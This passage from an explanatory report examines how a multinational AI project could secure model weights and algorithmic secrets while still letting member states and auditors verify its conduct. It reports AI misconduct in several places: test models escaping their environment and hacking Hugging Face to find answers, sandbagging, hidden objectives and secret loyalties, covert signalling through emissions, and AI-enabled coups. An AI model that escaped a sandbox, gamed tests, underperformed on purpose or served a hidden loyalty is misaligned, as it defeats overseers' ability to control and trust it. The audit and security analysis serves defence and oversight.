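# Weight security and oversight in a joint AI project

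## The project, its secrets and its overseers

In a joint AI project, the governments of several states together fund and oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The closest precedents are international ventures in other fields, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. Unlike a physics laboratory, an AI project would make things that foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal. It would therefore need strict secrecy, which would limit what member states, auditors, parliaments and citizens could find out about its conduct.

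Joint projects of this kind exist only on paper so far. Two of the proposals show how differently states might go about it.

### Two proposals

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the more concrete proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies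 to do the development. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. Members would stop training frontier models (the most capable of their day) outside the project, and the project would have very strong information security.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train their own frontier models. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

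MacAskill modelled this on Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of Intelsat's votes and needed another 12.5% from other members for important decisions. Members also got free access to all inventions and technical data. MacAskill's draft treaty offers members profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but has no matching clause on technical data. The omission is understandable, since technical data are a large part of what a spy would want.

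The other proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), leaves out both superpowers. This memo, led from Oxford, addresses "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers of their own, but too few to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It also projects that the cost of a single leading training run will rise from about half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A mid-sized state can buy foreign systems and depend on the seller, or hold back and fall behind. The memo proposes that these countries pool money, computers and people instead, but it does not name founding members or set voting rules. It recommends that member states oversee the project while its appointed leaders keep freedom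 of action. It also recommends a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so some members would not host one.

### Why states might want one

Events in June 2026 illustrate the argument about dependency. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, on 2 June the AI company Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking and defensive abilities, to European bodies including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

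Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that even guaranteed access would give a country no say over how a model is trained, tested and controlled. A partner in a joint project would have some say. They concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, and that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States.

The attractions for the United States are different. MacAskill lists shared costs, foreign talent and secure priority access to chips. A coalition might also build a large enough lead over its rivals to slow down at dangerous moments, and it would make sole control of the technology harder for any one country to gain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reached a similar position by different reasoning and proposed a US-led partnership of allies and companies that would concentrate the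 largest training runs at heavily guarded sites.

The case for a joint project is not settled. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) treats pooled development as one strategy among several and sees more dependable value in controlling a supply-chain chokepoint, a component that the leading countries cannot do without. MacAskill holds the proposal tentatively and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He lists slower decisions among its drawbacks, along with the possibility that more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

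### What there is to steal

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips adjust these numbers repeatedly over weeks or months until the model performs well on its training data. The finished file holds the result of all that computing, data and engineering, so anyone who copies it has the model.

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. RAND (2024), a report by the American research organisation of that name, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The report estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged),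 which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

A developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall or control a stolen copy of a model's weights, which the holder can easily duplicate. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In a joint project, a single lapse in one member state could permanently end the advantage of all the members.

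The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so defenders monitoring the network have a chance of noticing when someone copies them out. The project's algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how that let someone train a comparable model, are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from every stage of the work, such as a better way to clean training data or a technique that improves a model after its main training. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. The experts whom the RAND team consulted said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

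A stolen method is worth less at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it. It may be worth more later, because it can improve every model the thief trains from then on, whereas stolen weights supply only one model. Such methods matter a great deal to progress. According to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

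A project can also cause harm outside its walls with a model that it never releases. Internal use covers everything staff do with a model inside the project, such as testing it, having it write code or having it work on its own successor. In July 2026, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. An overseer who watched only for public releases would have had no warning. MacAskill's draft treaty makes deploying a model a major decision, but it does not specify whether internal use counts as deployment. Members should settle this before they sign.

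### Who has a claim to check

Overseers are all those entitled to check the project's conduct, and they do not all have the same things at stake.

Member governments stand to lose most directly. They have put in money and, under MacAskill's terms, given up frontier training of their own, so they have no substitute if the project is used against them. The worst case he considers is that the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists, which would leave the other members subordinate to the United States.

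Auditors are outside specialists whom the members appoint to examine the project and report on it. Their credibility is at stake. If an auditor certifies a project that was breaking its rules, every government that relied on the certificate has been misled, and later certificates count for less. An auditor who sees too little may be worse than none, because people will still trust the certificate. Outsiders could also be falsely reassured about the project's security. RAND accepts that a developer cannot responsibly tell outsiders everything about its defences, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. Outsiders need some shared understanding of how much protection the measures give.

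Legislatures approve spending and hold ministers to account, but in a joint project they could lose control over both. A minister may know what the project is doing but have no right to tell parliament, or may have no way of finding out. In the nine-member design, eight of the legislatures also have no authority over officials of the country where most of the work is done, and can question only their own.

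The publics of the member states have the weakest claim and no vote, though they bear the consequences of a serious accident or an abuse of power. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens cannot opt out of tax offices, hospitals and schools that have come to rely on an AI supplier, whereas a company can change its supplier.

Governments have started to ask for this kind of access, though so far only from companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for qualified outside experts to assess frontier models with "sufficient access". They also called for states to consider a new international body that could verify compliance. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, four of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's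 project. The United States, which would be the project's main host, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom or Japan.

### A question and a refusal

Suppose the nine-member project is running. The United States is the host state, meaning that the main computers and staff are on its territory. The members have agreed on rules for training, including one MacAskill suggests, that the model must not be loyal to any single country or person. The Dutch government asks whether last month's training run followed the rules. The project's security office replies that the answer is restricted.

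The office may have good reasons to refuse. To show that the run followed the rules, it might have to hand over the training data, code and logs, which contain the algorithmic secrets. Once these reach The Hague, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal them there as well. If the other seven partners also ask for and receive them, the service can try in nine capitals. Most security officers would consider it their job to refuse every such request.

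But the office would send the same reply if the host state had quietly added its own training to make the model favour American interests, so the Dutch government cannot tell from the reply which situation it is in. It also cannot force a better answer, because even if all eight partners and every other voting shareholder sided with the Dutch, they would hold less than half of the votes, too few for an ordinary decision, let alone a major one.

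The project must therefore plan for two adversaries. The first is the outside thief, above all a rival state's intelligence service. Keeping out the most capable of these services requires Security Level 5, RAND's highest grade of protection. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Some rivals can do this without breaking in to steal the weights, because they only need enough access to query the model.

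The second adversary is the project's most powerful member. The June 2026 order is the closest precedent, but an imperfect one, because the foreigners who lost access were customers and employees of a private company, with no treaty to invoke, and the order lasted less than three weeks. Still, a government with the leading developer on its soil shut out its allies overnight on grounds it did not explain. Power would be more evenly divided in a partnership of middle powers, but some member would still host the core facilities, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the hardware would come from American companies.

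To guard against this danger, MacAskill's design gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres, and splits the encrypted weights among the founders so that no member can unlock them alone. These measures would constrain a host that had openly broken with its partners, but they help much less against a breach that nobody outside the host's staff has noticed. The Dutch prime minister could shut down the data centres on a suspicion, halting a project that eight allies have paid for, or leave them running and hope that the security office had an honest reason to refuse.

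## What protection against state espionage demands

### The attacker

The five security levels come from the 2024 RAND report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each security level to the class it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes in their 2026 report on algorithmic secrets.

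| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Duration | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

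The attackers at Security Level 5 (SL5) also have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, access that their state has built up over decades, legal cover and the power to intercept communications networks. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but only a handful at SL5. A joint project should expect to be a target of one of those few, since it would hold the best model of several states. Even SL5 security offers no guarantee, because RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations, whereas systems at lower levels "likely" stop the operations at their own level.

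AI may let the weaker classes of attacker do more than the head counts and budgets in the table suggest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for the United States, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. Attackers could also adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who often have to evaluate and approve a tool before using it.

### A network with no way in

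In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top level into specific controls. They published this first draft in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. They wrote it for companies, and its rules give an outside inspector the same status as any other visitor.

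The draft protects a model's outputs as well as its weights, because a rival could use the outputs to train a copy. An auditor's transcript of questions and answers would therefore be a protected asset.

All work on the most sensitive models takes place on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world. Several sites can share the network over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Overseers lose remote access, so an official in The Hague could not log in to check on a training run, and no live data could reach a ministry. The Dutch government could build an office to the full security standard and join it to the network. But every such office would give a spy another place to break in, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand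 a state attacker.

Within this network, the weights are kept in weight enclaves, isolated zones that each occupy part of a single site. (These differ from secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside processors.) All work that requires direct access to the weights happens there, including training the model, running it and studying its internal workings. Staff elsewhere on the network can send the model questions through a controlled interface. An overseer with the same access could test how the model behaves, but could not look inside it for signs of a hidden loyalty to one country.

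The rules for weight enclaves also affect where a joint project can train its models. No network may connect two weight enclaves directly, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. In MacAskill's project, the partners' data centres could then run finished models or train smaller ones, but might be unable to take part in the largest training run. That run would probably take place in the host state, where the partners have the least control.

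### Signed code and screened questions

A few lines of malicious code could copy the weights, so a weight enclave runs only code that the project has tested and cryptographically signed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the chips check it before running any code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave.

When a test gives a strange result, auditors often need to change the test and run it again the same afternoon. Under the draft, each new program would first go back through review. The reviewers would learn what the auditors were looking for, and whoever held the signing key could refuse to sign. Managers with something to hide could delay a test for weeks and claim they were being cautious. A treaty could limit this abuse by setting a deadline for reviewing auditors' code and assigning the review to people who do not report to the project's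 managers.

Incoming data, including training data, prompts and test questions, goes through a similar process. It waits in a separate staging area while automated filters check for malicious content, including jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But an auditor has to send such prompts to test the safeguards. The filters would quarantine the test until a human reviewer cleared it, so the project's staff might read the questions before the model received them.

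Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available filters are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers. An honest auditor who declares the contents of a test could therefore face a longer delay than a spy who disguises an attack. The project could exempt auditors' tests from the filters, but a spy who obtained an auditor's files could then use the exemption.

### Buildings that keep signals in

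The hardware and everyone who uses it must be in what the draft calls Red Zones. These are modeled on the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows where safety codes allow. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped spy can use to work out what the computers are processing. The draft therefore requires shielding around the building and more around the racks in the weight enclaves. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels across most radio frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues give another reason for this shielding, which is that an advanced model might learn to vary these emissions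 to communicate secretly with someone outside.

The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones. An inspector could not photograph a rack, record an interview or call a specialist back home, and the partners could not install cameras to watch the machines between visits. Inspectors would leave with only their memories and whatever notes the security office agreed to release. If the project later disputed their account, they would have little evidence to counter its logs.

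### Vetting and escorts

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers according to how close they work to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two tiers also go through interviews. The organisation repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and those in the highest tier also accept restrictions on later employment.

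These rules are hard to apply to an inspector from a partner government, whose job requires talking to people the host state considers foreigners. The specialists partners most want to send might also refuse limits on their future careers. A more serious problem is deciding who does the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and that organisations may need government help. In a joint project, the obvious choice is the host government, which would then have a say in who inspects it. The draft lists how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard as an open question.

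Only people in the top tier may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one tier down, needs a top-tier escort throughout, and the project logs everything they do. Escort rules can limit the size of an inspection. The US Department of Energy's *Escort Procedures for Visitors* (2024) allows no more than three visitors per cleared escort in security areas at the department's headquarters. At that ratio, a team with one inspector from each of MacAskill's eight partner states would need three escorts. The department also restricts escorting by foreign nationals, even those with clearances.

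Constant escorts would also deprive inspectors of privacy. An employee who suspected wrongdoing would have to speak up in front of a colleague, and management could see from the logs which machines and files the inspectors had examined.

Two-person rules could also help the overseers. Under the draft, sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, and the system can enforce this by giving each of them only part of a cryptographic key. If the treaty required the two to come from different member states, the host's staff could not copy or alter the weights on their own. Foreign recruiters would have more people to approach, because a second country's citizens would also hold parts of the key, but a spy who recruited one of the two would still lack the other part.

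### The limit on outgoing data

A thief who gets past every other control still has to move the weights out. The draft therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the limit according to the size of its model and the threat it expects.

Transferring a file takes its size in bits divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A 10-kilobyte audit report is 80,000 bits and takes 0.08 seconds at the same rate.

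Ninety-three days is too short if the attacker has years. A thief who could run code in the enclave might also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, and a fourfold reduction would cut the time to 23 days. To make one terabyte take ten years, the project would have to lower the limit to about 25 kilobits per second. The audit report would still take only about three seconds to send, so even a very strict limit would not hold up short reports.

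A terabyte of training logs takes as long to send out of the enclave as a terabyte of weights, so auditors who needed large logs would have to study them inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out, such as combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. An overseer outside would then see only averages and bare answers, and would miss any reasoning in which the model worked out how to mislead its testers.

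The ten-kilobyte limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. Ten kilobytes holds roughly 1,700 words of plain text, and a secret method can fit into a few sentences. An auditor who explained in detail why a training run was safe could reveal such a method by accident, and a dishonest one could hide it in the report. Someone therefore has to read each report before it leaves. If the project's security office does this, it can censor the project's auditors.

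### Protecting what people know

A project can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore set out a separate five-level scale for protecting algorithmic secrets, in addition to protecting the weights. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal methods. The 2024 report on weights did not include six of these, among them drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, exploiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about spies who work through people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

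At the top level, staff can discuss the methods only in approved places, face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. The project divides its knowledge into compartments, each open only to named people who need it. Nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments may belong to another at the same time. This limits how much one spy can steal, but also how much of the project any one overseer can see.

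From the fourth level up, the benchmark includes canary traps. The organisation plants slightly altered versions of training recipes or internal documents, so that a leaked copy points to whoever leaked it. An auditor might unknowingly rely on an altered version. Worse, if an auditor found a false record, the project could claim it was a trap. The members would need a sealed list of the altered documents, made in advance and held by someone outside the project's management.

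The benchmark also has a rule that would make a joint project impossible. At the fifth level, only people cleared by a single country may see the most sensitive methods, and the organisation does not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign staff. In MacAskill's nine-member project, this would exclude eight of the founders. The members would have to relax the rule and agree on a common vetting standard, which would be only as strong as the weakest national service applying it.

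Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow different levels for different assets. An organisation might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. They also note that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others stay valuable for years. A joint project could protect its weights at SL5, apply the strictest rules to a few methods of lasting value and let vetted overseers see most of the rest. That would mean accepting a higher risk that some methods leak, including to the rival states best equipped to use them.

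Some of the experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states. The two groups largely agreed on the costs and the threat, but differed on whether a given organisation's secrets justified the disruption. A joint project's members would have to settle this, and those that spend most on intelligence would probably push for the stricter rules.

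### Secret keys and secret designs

Keys, weights and the most valuable methods have to stay secret because a thief can use them directly. It is less clear that the design of the defences must stay secret. Computer scientists call it "security by obscurity" when a system's safety relies on attackers not knowing how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the opposing view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key then needs to be secret, and its owner can replace it if it leaks.

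Hall and colleagues argue that relying on obscurity creates false confidence. It also keeps out people who would find and report flaws, leaving those flaws for an attacker to discover. Security researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw first and publish it later, which leaves time for a repair. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding the design of an already well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to find out how it works. They object to secrecy as the main defence, but not as one layer among several.

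That concession matters more when the attacker is a state. An intelligence service with 1,000 people on the job can use very small details. For example, if it knows who makes the encryption devices, it knows which supplier to infiltrate. Openness also helps less with a building than with software. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Few honest outsiders would study the floor plan of one data centre, and replacing a badly built wall takes much longer than correcting a program.

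The case for disclosing encryption methods and general architecture is therefore strong, but the case for disclosing floor plans, guard rotas and alarm settings is weak. Experts from several AI companies helped write the SL5 draft, which is public, and this suggests that they see little danger in disclosing the general design. A joint project could publish a list of its controls and let vetted specialists from every member state examine the details.

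This gives the members a way to judge a refusal from the security office. The office needs no special reason to withhold a key, but it would need a very good reason not to tell member governments whether an independent review had found the controls working. The draft does not require such a review for buildings, since the organisation's own security chief or site manager certifies that they meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives much assurance. In a joint project, the partners would have to rely solely on staff in the host state to tell them whether the weights they had paid for were safe.

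Testing the defences raises a similar difficulty. Nevo recommends that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every three months. Few organisations are better qualified, but if the United States hosted the joint project, all three would belong to the member that the partners most need to restrain. They would learn the weak points in the controls on their own government. The partners should have their own specialists on the testing team and receive the full results.

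### How far laboratories are from SL5

Current best practice at AI companies falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group expects that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The models most worth stealing would then exist before adequate defences did. In its March 2026 draft, the group aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to.

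The position is similar for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably already have the first two levels of protection. They think an ordinary company could reach the third, though with noticeable constraints on its work. A company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fourth and fifth.

Some of the facilities and chips needed do not exist yet and take years to make. Nevo found in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and estimated that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to protect data in memory, and that manufacturers' security claims do not cover physical attacks. They want each AI chip to protect its own memory and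 resist tampering, features that engineers must design in before production starts.

A joint project would face the same delays, but it could plan for oversight from the beginning. Inspectors need rooms inside the shielded area, auditors need a way to get their code signed and their reports out, and partners may want chips that let them verify which software is running. These are much easier to provide before the walls are up and the chips are in production. Before the security engineers finish their plans, the members should therefore agree on what their overseers need to see.

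## What overseers need to see

To support oversight, security engineers need to know which facts overseers will want to check and what evidence would settle each one. Most questions from a member government, an auditor or a legislature would concern six claims that a joint project makes about itself.

| Claim | Least evidence that would settle it | Secret the evidence touches |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Independent tests without safeguards, after some extra training | Dangerous answers, and outputs that could train a copy |
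| Which training runs took place, and that there were no others | A full list of chips and a record of what each one did | The size, timing and failures of the research |
| The model has no hidden objective or loyalty | Training data, code and change history, plus tests of the model (and even these may not settle it) | Nearly all the algorithmic secrets |
| The model in use is the one tested | Matching fingerprints of the weights and settings | Very little |
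| Who uses the model, and for what | Usage logs that include each user's role | The members' own confidential work |
| The weights are well protected | Independent tests of the defences | The weaknesses themselves |

The project can show that the model in use is the one auditors tested while revealing almost nothing else, but a search for hidden loyalties could expose most of the project's methods. A security office that applies one rule to every request will therefore refuse some harmless ones.

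### What the model can do

Overseers mostly want to know the worst a model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, that auditors can set an upper limit on the danger only by testing a version without safeguards, because the safeguards might fail. An intruder in such a test session could use the model as a weapon. Auditors also need to keep their questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) also addresses this problem.

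A model may score lower on tests than it is able to, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors would notice. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability, and another team tried to identify those two. The auditors first had 160 person-hours in which they could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

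Permission to train was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an overseer who wants to know what a model can do needs only the higher score, not the reason for the lower one. Overseers should therefore insist on the right to train a copy of the model briefly before testing it. The training would have to take place inside the weight enclave. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which they deliberately trained to underperform, may have been easier to restore than a model that began sandbagging on its own.

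### Which training runs took place

A project can easily produce records of a training run that followed the rules, but to show that there were no other runs, it has to account for all of its computing power. Suppose it has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the accounts are accurate to within 1%, as many as 720,000 chip-hours could be missing, equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month. That is too little to train a competing frontier model in secret, but probably plenty to alter a finished one with a short extra round of training. The overseers also need to know that the list of chips is complete, since the host state could own others it has not declared.

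These records are less sensitive than the code, but a rival would still value them. They show when each run started, how large it was and which runs the project abandoned, so the rival could avoid repeating the abandoned ones.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Audits at the two lower levels take a few weeks to several months. Auditors at these levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they cannot detect undisclosed training runs. At the third level, auditors have continuous access for several years and may examine anything, which should reveal any major hidden run. The fourth level adds tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several independent teams, and is meant to catch even fairly small runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, though they thought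 both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

The partners in a joint project worry mainly that the host might deceive them, which the two lower levels would not rule out. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the price of one frontier training run, so cost is no reason to settle for the lower ones. The harder problem is technical, because the project's own staff keep the records, and the cryptographic proofs that would make those records hard to fake are still immature.

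### Whether the model serves someone else

A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without its users or auditors knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, notes that one widely available frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This falls far short of a plot, but it shows that a model can favour one person without its users' agreement.

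The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective is the auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to chase high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that simply asking the model never worked in realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objective. This is encouraging for auditors with deep access, although the game involved one model and four teams.

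Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger trial, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what partners would fear from a host state. An AI agent replaced the human auditors and could make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. When another AI model supplied it with a wide range of prompts, its success rate rose to 52–58%, depending on the method. These methods went beyond ordinary chat, for example by fixing the first words of the model's answer, but they did not require seeing the weights.

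Tools for looking inside the model helped with some of the easier models, but overall they did less well than the varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. Deeper access therefore does not always lead auditors to find more. The agent often used its tools badly, so skilled people might have done better. None of the tools let it read the training data.

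Auditors may benefit most from seeing the training data. Lamerton and Roger planted secret loyalties in models of several sizes and audited them through conversation and similar methods. The standard techniques found nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model served, and even then no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. But an AI monitor that read samples of the training data flagged planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data. Lamerton and Roger tested few samples and warn that a more sophisticated saboteur might disguise the data.

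In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend giving auditors very broad access. This would include the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code and other relevant logs. They argue that inserting a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in the code and data than in the finished model. But a spy would want the same files. If a company will not give outsiders full access, the report suggests that an internal team do the deeper audit while outside auditors work with less. In a joint project, that internal team would need members from several states, or the partners would be relying on the host's word. Even if auditors had full access and found nothing, they could not be certain that the model had no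 secret loyalty.

### Which model is running, and for whom

An honest audit is of little use if the project then runs a different model. A cryptographic commitment can guard against this with little effort. Software computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if the file changes but can't be used to reconstruct the weights. Forethought recommends taking the fingerprint immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. In a joint project, every member government could hold a copy and ask for regular comparisons with the model in use.

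A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file, but not that the file was sound to begin with or that the project's computers are running it. The same weights can also behave differently under different settings. Brundage and colleagues list several that matter, including standing instructions to the model, filters on its answers and the tools it may use. Developers also keep many versions of a model at once, some with wider permissions for internal use, so an accurate audit of one version can miss a riskier one. Overseers therefore need a list of every version in use and a fingerprint of each one's weights and settings.

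Overseers also need to know who is using these versions. They may learn little from a single conversation, because lawful work and the early stages of misuse can look alike. For example, someone looking for flaws in software may intend to repair or exploit them. Forethought therefore recommends that reviewers study logs over time, along with each user's role and duties.

In a joint project, these logs would contain the members' secrets. If the German foreign ministry used the model to prepare for a negotiation, Germany would not want American or Japanese reviewers to read its questions. Each member would want to see the others' logs and hide its own. Overseers could start with totals showing which office used the model, for what general purpose and with how much computing power. If one official suddenly used a tenth of the project's chips, overseers would know to ask why without reading any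 prompts. Totals would not reveal misuse that needs little computing power, so reviewers would still have to read some conversations in full.

### How secrecy can help a small group seize power

Overseers need this evidence most if someone inside the project intends to misuse it. Forethought argues that advanced AI could enable a small group, or even one person, to take control of a country, including an established democracy. In the past, coup leaders needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse or warn others. AI systems could replace many of these people. The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

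Secrecy would help the plotters at each step. The head of a project could demand sole access to the best model on security grounds. As AI took over more of the research, fewer employees would be left to notice what the head was doing. The head could then order the AI to build a secret loyalty into its successor. That model would pass the loyalty on to later models, and the armed forces would eventually adopt one of them. Outsiders might not know that models this capable existed. When the report appeared in April 2025, developers did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also underperform in tests if the head ordered it to.

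A single dominant project would be especially hard to check. Its staff would know far more than anyone else, including outside auditors, about how to insert and detect loyalties. The project's own audit would be unreliable too, because the AI systems doing it might share the loyalty. MacAskill's plan, under which members give up frontier training elsewhere, would create such a project. Forethought accepts that centralising development could improve security and reduce racing between developers. If a government does centralise, the report recommends that legislatures, courts and ideally allied nations oversee the project. A joint project already includes allied nations, but they can help oversee it only if they have enough information.

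Forethought recommends that AI projects disclose:

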